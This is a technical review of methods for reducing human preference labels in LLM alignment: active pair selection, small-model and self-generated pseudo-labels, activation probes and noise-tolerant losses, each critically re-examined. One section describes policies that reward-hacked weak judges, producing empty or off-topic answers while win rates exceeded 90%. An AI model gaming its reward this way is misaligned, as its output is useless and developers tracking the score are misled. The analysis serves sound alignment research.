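Guo and colleagues got their most striking result with UltraFeedback's original labels, which they call human but which GPT-4 produced. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The comparison doesn't include training on a random tenth of the prompts. That might also have come close to the full dataset's win rate, because quality grows so slowly with the number of labels.

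## Testing active selection against random selection

Random selection takes almost no effort, so an active selection rule is worth using only if it gives better results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection on four recent models, using the same number of labels for both methods, and found no consistent benefit from active selection. The active selection rule it tested had beaten random selection two years earlier on smaller, older models.

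### Labelling the policy's most confident rankings

That rule comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). Active Preference Learning (APL) needs no separate reward model because it uses DPO's implicit score, which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability.

The policy generates two responses to each of a few thousand prompts, and APL selects the 128 pairs whose responses differ most in score to be labelled. An optional earlier step keeps only the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y|x) over eight sampled responses. After each batch, the researchers reset the policy and retrained it on all the labels so far.

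A large gap means the policy strongly favours one response. If the annotator disagrees, DPO makes a large correction, and Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find as many of these confident mistakes as possible. But choosing large-gap pairs also selects confident rankings that are correct. DPO gives a pair with no gap a weight of 0.5. With a gap of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the policy ranked the pair wrongly and 0.12 if it ranked it correctly. Large-gap pairs therefore get more weight on average only if the policy is wrong about them more than half the time. If the policy's predicted probability p that the annotator will prefer a given response is accurate, the average weight is 2p(1 − p), which is highest for pairs with no gap. The weight is only part of the update, though, and the texts in large-gap pairs may differ more, which could make the update larger.

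The rule worked in their experiment, which used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. It compared the reviews with the starting model's reviews, and the summaries with human-written ones. The win rates are averages over nine runs.

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest gap | Entropy, then largest gap |
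|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, APL with 512 labels did about as well as random selection with 768, so it needed roughly a third fewer labels. On summaries, APL with 384 labels beat random selection with 512. The first batch brought no clear benefit, which is expected because the policy still equals the reference model at that point, so every implicit score is zero.

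### Labelling pairs that would change the weights in a new way

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, also used the policy's implicit scores, but looked at how a label would change the policy. Lin and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It selects the pair with the largest value of

‖ ∇r̂(x, y₁) − ∇r̂(x, y₂) ‖, measured with V⁻¹

Here ∇r̂ is the change in the policy's weights that would raise a response's implicit score, r̂, fastest. The matrix V records the directions that the labelled pairs already cover, and measuring with its inverse gives those directions less weight. Labelling one pair therefore moves similar pairs down the ranking. The formula doesn't include the predicted winner, so it doesn't directly favour close or lopsided pairs.

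Lin and colleagues proved that this quantity limits the error in the estimated score gap. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network is fully connected and very wide. One of the required results is still unproved for transformers, the type of network used in language models. The proof also doesn't cover the quality of the trained policy.

In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and the selection rule chose 50 of them. The policies were Llama-2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B. A reward model trained on human labels both labelled the pairs and scored the finished policies. ActiveDPO generally earned higher average rewards than random selection, but Lin and colleagues didn't calculate how many labels this saved. They also noted that selection methods tend to give similar results on larger models and noisy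 datasets.

In this experiment, APL did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2, where its early lead disappeared in later rounds. Lin and colleagues think that as the policy learns, a large gap increasingly means that the policy already ranks the pair correctly. This explanation fits the weight calculation above, but they didn't test it separately.

They also found that the best data depends on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma on two different parts of a dataset, then trained both versions on the same three sets of preferences. The set that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. Jinnai and Honda had some success reusing AEPO's pairs on another model, but this result suggests that reuse won't always work.

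### Why some problems need far fewer labels

Most guarantees for active selection describe the worst case. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead derive the number of labels needed to predict the preferred response in every pair, based on the difficulty of the particular set of pairs. They assume that each pair has fixed numerical features, that the true score gap is a linear function of those features, that labels follow a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, and that no pair is exactly tied.

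The simpler rule estimates each pair's gap g and a margin of error D, then selects the pair with the largest D − |g| for labelling. Once |g| exceeds D, the winner is clear, so another label on that pair would be wasted even if the size of the gap were still uncertain.

Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one with a much smaller gap, ε. Finding the winner of a pair takes roughly 1/gap² labels. A method that keeps all the margins of error about equal gives every pair as many labels as the hardest pair needs, about d/ε² in total. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. There would be no saving of this kind if all the pairs were equally hard.

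They also proved that no reliable method can do much better than their second, more complicated algorithm. If no preference is more lopsided than 99:1, the main term in that algorithm's label count is within a factor of about 13 of the theoretical minimum, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Before fitting the final model, the algorithm also has to collect a fresh label for every pair it chose.

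On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Zhao and Jun's simpler rule led to more accurate predictions of human choices than random selection and four other rules. They trained only a linear score on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model. When they used this score to pick the best of eight answers, their rule again tended to lead, but some of the margins of error included zero. They did not train a policy, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

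Their rule subtracts the estimated gap, while APL selects pairs with the largest gap. But the theory is about predicting winners, and ActiveUltraFeedback showed that pairs with an obvious winner can be very useful for DPO.

### The 2026 test on newer models

Oh and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on harmlessness and helpfulness with Anthropic's data, and on general instruction-following with UltraFeedback. They first fine-tuned each model on good answers, then trained it with online DPO on its own newly generated responses. Judging by the settings, each run seems to have used about 10,000 labels. Their version of APL selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit score gap.

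The labels came from three reward models and the GPT-5 family. DeBERTa was a deliberately weak judge, Skywork was a strong one, and Beaver was trained for safety. The judge that labelled the pairs also compared the finished policy with the starting model. As a separate check, the team measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

They reported 27 comparisons, each averaged over three runs. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 and APL in 10. In six of those 10, random selection's average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points, so some of its runs probably broke down. In the other four, APL led by two points or less. This table shows some of the largest differences.

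| Setting and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
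| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 | −9.50 |

With judges from the GPT-5 family, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback, two of these judges slightly preferred the starting model to the policy trained with APL.

APL also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of generating responses, selecting pairs and training took 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters less if people supply the labels. If a cycle covers 64 labels, they would cost $19 at the 30 cents each that Dubois and colleagues paid, while the extra three minutes on one graphics processor would cost about 14 cents at an assumed $3 an hour. APL did not improve on random selection, which is a stronger argument against it here than its slowness.

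### High win rates from broken policies

Oh and colleagues found that, with DeBERTa as the judge, win rates often rose above 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten points. The policies had over-optimised a weak reward. For example, one responded to a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election had not been rigged.

The averages suggest that the worst collapses also lowered the win rate. On harmlessness, Llama with random selection averaged 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Three win rates can have that average and spread only if two are above 90% and one is about 29%. The accuracy figures suggest that one run lost about 30 points of accuracy and the other two about two each. Qwen3 1.7B is a clearer example of a misleading win rate. With random selection it averaged 97.9%, with little variation between runs, yet lost 5.3 points of accuracy.

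Beaver also rewarded empty answers. In one run, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Empty answers are harmless but useless, so a developer who watched only the win rate would have wrongly thought that training was going well.

### The collapses that APL avoided

On harmlessness, APL avoided several of these breakdowns. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma lost an average of 9.55 points of accuracy under random selection but gained 0.06 under APL. Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may stabilise fragile training by filtering the pairs.

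This didn't hold on UltraFeedback, where average accuracy fell by more than nine points three times with APL and three times with random selection. Across all 27 comparisons, falls that large occurred three times with APL and six times with random selection. Each fall probably reflects one bad run out of three, so the difference between the methods could easily be due to chance. With a GPT-5 judge, no average fell by more than 0.1 points, which suggests that a better judge may prevent such falls more reliably than APL.

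### Why selection helped in some experiments and not in others

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Who wrote the responses | What guided the selection | What the rule favoured | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 models | a separate reward model | a likely winner and a likely loser | random pairs from the same models |
| Asghari and colleagues | the current policy | a separate reward model | uncertain outcomes | offline training |
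| Singhal and colleagues | the current policy | several reward models | prompts on which they disagree | online DPO without selection |
| Muldrew and colleagues | the current policy | the policy itself | large gaps | random pairs from the current policy |
| Lin and colleagues | the current policy | the policy itself | new directions in the weights | random pairs from the current policy |
| Oh and colleagues | the current policy | the policy itself | high entropy, then large gaps | random pairs from the current policy |

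Melikidze and colleagues found direct evidence that the source of the responses matters. When they used only their 15 largest models, one of their gap-based rules lost most of its benefit. Answers from a single policy probably vary less in quality than answers from 30 models, so a rule like APL would find few wide gaps. Oh and colleagues didn't vary the source, so whether this happened in their experiment is conjecture. Using a single policy doesn't always prevent active selection from helping. Singhal and colleagues drew every response from the current policy, and choosing prompts by disagreement still beat choosing them at random.

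How the gap is estimated may matter just as much, but none of these experiments replaced the policy's own scores with a separate reward model while keeping everything else the same. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the reward model had learned from many earlier preference labels, and the selected pairs had wide gaps in the judge's scores. APL's scores start at zero and depend on the labels collected so far. They also add up changes in probability over every word, so a large gap could partly reflect a difference in length. Measuring the judged quality gap of the pairs that APL selects would be a good check.

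Lin and colleagues tested the selection rule itself by keeping the policies, labelling and training the same. Their rule did better than random selection on Llama-2, and APL did worse. Oh and colleagues tested only APL, which they list as a limitation, so their result is weak evidence about rules based on variety or on disagreement between reward models. APL's entropy step might even do harm. Entropy adds up over words, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers and could narrow the range of prompts. In Muldrew and colleagues' experiment, entropy alone had no consistent advantage over random selection.

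The results also differ partly because the studies use different baselines. DeepMind's tenfold saving is relative to offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues' random baseline already had fresh responses. The training loss can also narrow the gap between active and random selection. In ActiveUltraFeedback, random pairs did nearly as well as actively selected ones under SimPO.

Oh and colleagues' explanation is that modern models have already learned most of what they need, so almost any sample of their answers is good enough for training. They didn't run the same test on an older model, so this remains a hypothesis. If it were right, we would expect active and random selection to tie. But random selection won every comparison judged by GPT-5, and Singhal and colleagues got gains from active selection on recent models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

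The timing of a comparison could also hide a saving, because a rule can reach a given quality with fewer labels and still finish level with random selection. Oh and colleagues compared finished policies, while Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels or fewer. On film reviews, the largest-gap rule's lead shrank from six points at 256 labels to two at 768, although on summaries it grew. Early savings wouldn't explain why APL finished behind random selection with the GPT-5 judges. Repeating that test with a separate reward model choosing the pairs, and recording the win rate after every thousand labels, would show whether the problem lies in APL's estimates or in active selection itself.

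## Extending a few human labels to unlabelled data

A developer can have people label a random share of the pairs, rather than using active selection to look for the most useful ones, then train a model on those labels and use it to label the rest. These pseudo-labels cost almost nothing, but they contain no new human judgement, so they can only reflect what the model learned from the human labels and from earlier training.

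Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) reported in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* that human labels on 30% of a dataset, extended by a very small model, train a better policy than human labels on all of it.

### A small model as the annotator

Their method builds on earlier work by Tao and Li, who used models as small as 125 million parameters (OPT-125M) to label pairs for much larger policies. Tao and Li trained the small model with DPO on the human-labelled pairs, then used its implicit scores to pick a winner in each unlabelled pair. They trained the larger policy on these pseudo-labels as if people had supplied them.

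Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO) instead trains the small model as a Bradley-Terry reward model. In Afzali and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, this raised its agreement with human labels from 52–57% to 63–69%. CW-PO also multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

C = 2 · ( σ(s_w − s_l) − ½ )

Here s_w is the small model's score for the response it prefers and s_l is its score for the other one.

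| Score gap | Predicted chance that the preferred response wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.99 |

A pair with a gap of 2 therefore counts almost eight times as much as a pair with a gap of 0.2. The idea came from an experiment in which policies trained on only the most confident 30% of the pseudo-labels did better than policies trained on all of them. Weighting avoids the need for a cut-off, which would differ between datasets.

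The annotator doesn't have to be large. Increasing its size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised average agreement with human labels only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Adding human labels beyond three tenths of the data also helped little. OPT-125M reached 60.4% when trained on a tenth of the data, 64.8% on three tenths and 64.9% on half.

### Testing the claim that 30% of the labels beat all of them

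Each score below is the percentage of test prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained policy's answer above the starting model's. TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries.

| Policy | Dataset | All human labels | CW-PO with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | Harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | Helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | Both combined | 71.9 | 69.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | TL;DR | 54.2 | 59.5 |
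| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmlessness | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Helpfulness | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Both combined | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TL;DR | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-PO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but 30% of these datasets is still a lot of labels. The combined harmlessness and helpfulness data had 70,781 pairs after the team removed long samples, so CW-PO used about 21,000 human labels. Aouad and colleagues found that quality grows very slowly with the label count, so dropping 70% of the labels may reduce quality only slightly even without CW-PO. In another comparison, CW-PO and ordinary DPO used the same human labels, with no pseudo-labels for DPO, and CW-PO did better at every split.

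Each score comes from a single training run, and some apparently identical settings have very different scores in different parts of the study. OPT 1.3B trained on human labels for the combined data scores 71.5 in one table and 64.4 in another, and Qwen2.5 3B trained with CW-PO scores 73.3 and 61.3. These unexplained differences are larger than most of the claimed gains. They also affect the finding that inspired the method. For Qwen2.5 7B on the combined data, training on the most confident 30% of pseudo-labels gave 71.3, while training on all of them gave either 63.2 or 72.0. Discarding the uncertain pairs therefore either raised the score by 8.1 points or lowered it by 0.7. The published error bars can't resolve these discrepancies because they measure variation between parts of the test set, not between training runs.

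The starting models also differed, because before preference training Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned each policy on the winning responses, which people chose in one condition and the small model chose in the other. The judge apparently compared each policy with its own starting model. If the human-label policy started at a quality of 6 out of 10 and the CW-PO policy at 5, and both finished at 7, CW-PO would get the higher score even though the final policies were equally good.

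A more direct test used the reward model to compare answers from the two finished Qwen2.5 7B policies. CW-PO's answer scored higher on more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets. This comparison avoids the problem of different baselines, but it relies on one run and one reward model, and the policies still began from different fine-tuned models.

The advantage also seems to shrink for larger policies. On the combined data, CW-PO's lead over human labels fell from 9.9 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 1.8 points for the 14B version, and Afzali and colleagues note the same trend on their project page. They report that using 20% of the labels beat using all of them, by 70.3 to 69.7, but one run can't establish a difference that small.

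### How much noisy human labels could explain

A model's pseudo-labels can be more accurate than the human labels it was trained on. Mistakes by individual annotators partly cancel out when the model learns from thousands of labels, much as they do in a majority vote.

The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues measured on this kind of data is what one would expect if each human label picked the better response 75.5% of the time. OPT-125M agreed with 63.8% of the human labels in the combined data. If its mistakes were independent of theirs, its own accuracy q would satisfy

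0.755 · q + 0.245 · (1 − q) = 0.638

This gives q ≈ 77%, so the small model is about as accurate as one human labeller, even though it disagreed with more than a third of the human labels. The result depends heavily on the assumed human accuracy. If people were right 85% of the time, the small model would be right only 70% of the time.

Noise can therefore explain why CW-PO's pseudo-labels might match human ones on HH-RLHF, but not all of the study's results. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the original labels, CW-PO with DPO still led by about two points for both of the largest policies.

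The results for Tao and Li's method are harder to explain. On the combined data, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with their method produced labels that matched people's only 52.6% of the time. By the same calculation, its labels would be right about 55% of the time. Yet the 14-billion-parameter policy trained on those labels scored 81.4, compared with 78.8 for the one trained on human labels. Either the small model's mistakes happened to favour responses that the judge scores highly, or the score depends little on whether the labels are correct. Training a policy on random labels would help to distinguish these explanations, but Afzali and colleagues didn't do this.

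### What happens to pairs on which people disagree

If the small model's predicted probability p is accurate, the weight equals 2p − 1, which is the share of people who prefer the winner minus the share who prefer the loser. A pair that splits people 55:45 gets a weight of 0.10, and one that splits them 90:10 gets 0.80. A policy trained this way therefore learns mostly from pairs on which people largely agree.

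Low weight isn't the only loss. Let q now be the policy's own implied probability that the small model's chosen response wins. With many human labels on similar pairs, DPO's average pull on the score gap is p − q, which disappears once the policy reproduces the split. With one weighted pseudo-label per pair, the pull is

(2p − 1) · (1 − q)

The two pulls are equal at the start, when q is 50%. When q reaches 55% on the 55:45 pair, the pull from human labels is zero but the pull from CW-PO is still 0.045. If CW-PO training continued indefinitely, it would move the policy towards certainty that the majority's choice is right. Training stops well before that in practice, but none of the pseudo-labels represents the 45% who disagreed.

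Like any rule based on p alone, the weight doesn't distinguish pairs that are a matter of taste from pairs that the small model had too few labels to judge. Sending low-weight pairs to people for labelling is a separate method.

The mix of human labels also matters. In one test, Afzali and colleagues trained the small model on 80% helpfulness labels and 20% harmlessness labels, then used it to label an even mixture of the two kinds of data. Compared with using evenly mixed human labels, the policy's harmlessness score fell from 60.5 to 56.1 and its helpfulness score rose from 63.6 to 67.1. A policy could similarly reflect a group's preferences less well if that group supplies few of the labels.

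Weighting does not protect against confident mistakes. For a question about red ant stings, the small model chose advice to leave the stings open to the air over a reply that recommended soap and water. People had chosen the soap and water reply, but the pseudo-label still got a weight of 0.96.

### Policies that supply their own labels

CW-PO uses a separate small model as the annotator. A policy can also label responses itself, which avoids training a second model but means that it trains on its own labelling mistakes.

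Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) developed an influential early version, *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA). They tuned Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, with DPO on 2,000 labels from UltraFeedback. The tuned policy then generated two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts. They labelled the response whose probability had risen more since supervised fine-tuning as the winner, and trained the policy on these pairs. Two more rounds followed, with 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

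On AlpacaEval 2, SPA reached a length-corrected win rate of 15.4%, compared with 9.0% for DPO on the 2,000 labels alone. Zephyr, which started from the same fine-tuned model and used all of UltraFeedback's labels, reached 11.8%. But Zephyr trained offline, whereas SPA used fresh responses, so the comparison doesn't show that self-labelling beats real labels. Showing that would require a run with real labels on the same fresh responses. A closer control, which used the existing reward model PairRM to label fresh responses over several rounds, reached 11.9%.

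Results were less impressive on a stronger model, Llama 3 8B. SPA beat DPO on the seed labels by 9.5 points in uncorrected win rate, but by only 0.9 points after correcting for length. Much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses unpaired responses. Its method, SSPO, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. It uses the distributions of these scores among the winners and losers of the labelled pairs to find the threshold that separates them with the fewest expected mistakes. It then treats unpaired responses above the threshold as good and those below it as bad.

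Suppose the labelled winners' scores are spread evenly around −1.0 and the losers' scores are spread equally around −1.4, so the threshold is −1.2. Training then makes an unpaired response with a score of −1.1 more probable and one with a score of −1.5 less probable. SSPO updates the threshold as the policy changes. It relies on the labelled pairs at first, then gradually shifts towards the unpaired responses.

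The main result compares SSPO trained on 611 labelled pairs, 1% of UltraFeedback, with other methods trained on 6,113. SSPO also used 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat, a collection of example conversations. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the best baseline chosen separately for each row.

| Policy and measure | SSPO with 1% | Best baseline with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, length-corrected | 26.7% | 19.1% |
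| Mistral 7B, uncorrected | 18.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, length-corrected | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncorrected | 16.0% | 18.2% |

For these two models, the claimed tenfold saving appears only in Mistral's length-corrected win rate. Even there, part of the gain may come from the extra responses. Making good example responses more probable is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the main comparison has no baseline that simply fine-tunes on the extra responses. In one example, SSPO's answer about sewing on a button had a list of materials and numbered steps, much like a response in the unpaired data.

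A toy experiment raises the same question. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer the shortest word in a prompt to the longest, with half of the labels swapped so that they contained no information about which answer was right. SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy with ten labelled pairs, but only 56.3% with a hundred. They present this as robustness to noise, but the method must have learned which answer to prefer from something other than the labels, perhaps the unpaired data or GPT-2's existing tendencies.

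### How a policy's errors compound

Random mistakes in pseudo-labels tend to cancel out, but a model's mistakes are often in the same direction. Suppose people are indifferent to length, but the seed labels leave the policy with a slight preference for long answers. Given two equally good answers, it assigns the longer one a 55% chance of winning, which is a score gap of 0.2. The pseudo-label records only the winner, so the longer answer is labelled the winner in every such pair. If each round of training doubled the gap, the policy's estimate of the longer answer's chance of winning would change as follows.

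| Rounds of self-labelling | Score gap | Chance assigned to the longer answer | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 83% | 50% |

Adding prompts doesn't help, because every new pair repeats the mistake. Using the estimated probability as the pseudo-label would help, because a label of 55% has no further effect on a policy that already predicts 55%. Weighting by confidence helps at first, when the gap of 0.2 gives a weight of only 0.10, but by the third round the weight would be 0.66, so the protection weakens as the error grows.

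SPA includes a safeguard against label errors. During training, it finds the 10% of pairs on which the policy is least confident in the pseudo-label and moves a tenth of each label's weight to the other response. This changes only 1% of the total label weight and does not target wrong labels in which the policy is confident. To make the check less dependent on the model that assigned the labels, SPA exaggerates the policy's latest changes and uses the resulting model to estimate confidence. Together these steps raised the length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%. That gain is smaller than the variation from the choice of seed labels, as three different sets gave between 13.8% and 16.4% after two rounds.

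Kim and colleagues say that every round improved the policy, but their figures do not clearly show that the third did. The length-corrected win rate was 16.2% after two rounds in one table and 15.4% after three in another, while the uncorrected rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%. The answers may have become longer without getting better, although variation between runs could also explain these results.

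SSAPO, another self-labelling method that starts from 2,000 seed labels, trains the policy to withstand the worst plausible errors in its pseudo-labels. A simple version would assume that, say, five labels in every hundred are wrong, and that they are the five whose reversal would raise the loss most. In DPO, reversing a label raises the loss by exactly the policy's score gap for that pair, so the worst errors are on the pairs with the largest gaps. Training against these errors discourages very large gaps, but it can't correct an error that affects half of the pairs if the allowance covers only a few.

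A fixed annotator doesn't reinforce its own errors in this way, but it can fail when the policy's responses change. Afzali and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 3B in online training, where the small annotator labelled the policy's new responses. On the combined data, the policy scored 55.1, compared with 85.3 when an existing reward model of similar size supplied the labels. On TL;DR it scored 46.2, so the judge preferred the starting model more often than not. The annotator had learned from older responses and couldn't judge the new ones reliably. CW-PO's savings therefore don't extend to online training unless the annotator also gets new labels.

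### Reading preferences from a model's activations

Even if a policy judges its own answers poorly, its internal activations, the numbers a language model computes at each layer while processing a text, may still contain useful information. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026), Galatolo and Beloucif tested whether a simple classifier could find preferences in these activations.

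They ran each response from 500 labelled pairs through the model and recorded the activations for its last token at three layers just past the middle. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, to separate preferred responses from rejected ones. They used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs, marking the higher-scoring response in each as preferred. Training the probe took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

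For comparison, instruction-tuned models were given a rubric and asked to choose the better response. The table shows how often their choices matched the original labels. Nectar is another preference dataset.

| Labelling method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen3 0.6B | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Asking Llama 3.2 1B | 48.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Asking Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 66.7% | 54.4% |
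| Asking Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Asking Qwen3 14B | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |
| Probe on Qwen3 0.6B | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |

The two smallest models performed no better than chance on any dataset, and automatically improving the rubric made almost no difference for Qwen3 0.6B. The probe did better on the same small model, so the model's activations contained information that was missing from its answers. On HH-RLHF, the most subjective of the three datasets, even the 14-billion-parameter model performed at chance. That model did so well on Nectar that its problem on HH-RLHF was probably not a lack of ability but that its preferences differed from the annotators'. The same mismatch is a concern, on a larger scale, with large AI judges that need no human seed labels.

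If each annotator is right 75.5% of the time, as assumed above, a perfect labeller would match an annotator's labels on HH-RLHF 75.5% of the time. On that assumption, the probe's accuracy of 58% to 62% is well below the maximum. Galatolo and Beloucif instead put the ceiling at 63%, because that is how often annotators agree with each other.

The method may be most useful for groups whose preferences differ from those that models usually learn. On PRISM, which records annotators' backgrounds, winning and losing responses had distinct average activations in a pretrained Llama model, but the difference was much smaller in the version already tuned on standard preferences. The team also trained policies for one PRISM group, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. In six of eight tests, extending 500 of the group's labels produced responses closer to the group's preferred answers than training on all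 of its labels did. But closeness in an embedding is a rough measure, and nobody from the group judged the responses.

The abstract says that the method is competitive with baselines that have 50 to 100 times as many labels, but the more careful comparison shows a much smaller advantage. With DPO on HH-RLHF, policies trained on 50,000 probe labels beat those trained on 1,000 original labels for four of the five models, but did worse than those trained on 2,500 for all five. For those four models, the 500 seed labels were therefore equivalent to between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels, a two- to fivefold reduction in the labels needed. For the fifth, Gemma 3 4B, they were equivalent to fewer than 1,000.

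### Which training losses tolerate wrong labels

DPO's extra weight on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label becomes a drawback when the label is wrong. IPO's fixed target for the gap should limit how far any one label can push the policy. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Afzali and colleagues also tested, corrects for an assumed error rate ε:

L = [ (1 − ε) · L(label as given) − ε · L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

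If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of everything else, the errors cancel on average in the rDPO loss, leaving the loss for correct labels. Pseudo-labels break that assumption when their errors follow a pattern. The team set ε to 0.1, although its small models disagreed with 31% to 37% of the human labels on HH-RLHF. For their largest OPT policy, rDPO with unweighted pseudo-labels averaged 55.5, compared with 57.9 for ordinary DPO. With confidence weights, rDPO averaged 62.7 and DPO 60.3.

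Galatolo and Beloucif compared DPO and IPO with KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, and CPO, a contrastive loss. They trained policies on probe labels, the original 50,000 labels and random labels, using five models and three datasets. A language model judged the results. This table shows the number of comparisons in which the probe-label policy had more wins than losses, excluding ties.

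| Loss | Ahead of original labels | Ahead of random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| IPO | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| CPO | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| KTO | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

They conclude that IPO is the most robust loss because it often did as well with probe labels as with the original ones. But random labels usually did better still with IPO, which wouldn't happen if it had learned successfully from the preferences. A plausible explanation is that IPO damaged the policies under these settings, and that random labels did less damage because they pushed the policies in no consistent direction. With DPO, CPO and KTO, probe labels usually did better than random labels and worse than the original ones, as expected.

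A small human evaluation gave IPO more support. Four people compared answers from Llama 3.2 3B trained on HH-RLHF, and preferred the probe-label policy to the original-label policy by 76% to 19%. The automated judge favoured the original-label policy by 45% to 34%. It also favoured random labels over probe labels, whereas people preferred probe labels. Galatolo and Beloucif nevertheless say that people and the judge agreed on the direction of every comparison. The human percentages are consistent with only about twenty comparisons per pair of policies, so they don't settle whether the people or the automated judge was right.

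Label smoothing is a simple way to reduce the influence of wrong labels in DPO. It treats each label as having a fixed chance of being wrong, so the loss no longer rewards complete certainty. With Qwen3 0.6B on HH-RLHF, the policy trained on probe labels lost to the policy trained on the original labels in 63% of comparisons without smoothing, and in 33% when smoothing assumed a 40% chance of error. Its wins rose only from 17% to 25%, while ties rose from 20% to 43%, so smoothing mainly prevented the wrong labels from doing harm.

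## Replacing human labels with AI labels

A capable language model can also label pairs of responses without the few human judgements that pseudo-labelling needs. A developer describes what a good response looks like, shows the model two responses and asks which is better. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Two early experiments, in which people judged the results, showed that it could work.

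### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first RLHF assistants often dodged sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a model that applied 16 written principles. People still supplied all 135,296 helpfulness labels.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrites the answer. Four rounds of this on each of 182,831 prompts produced the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

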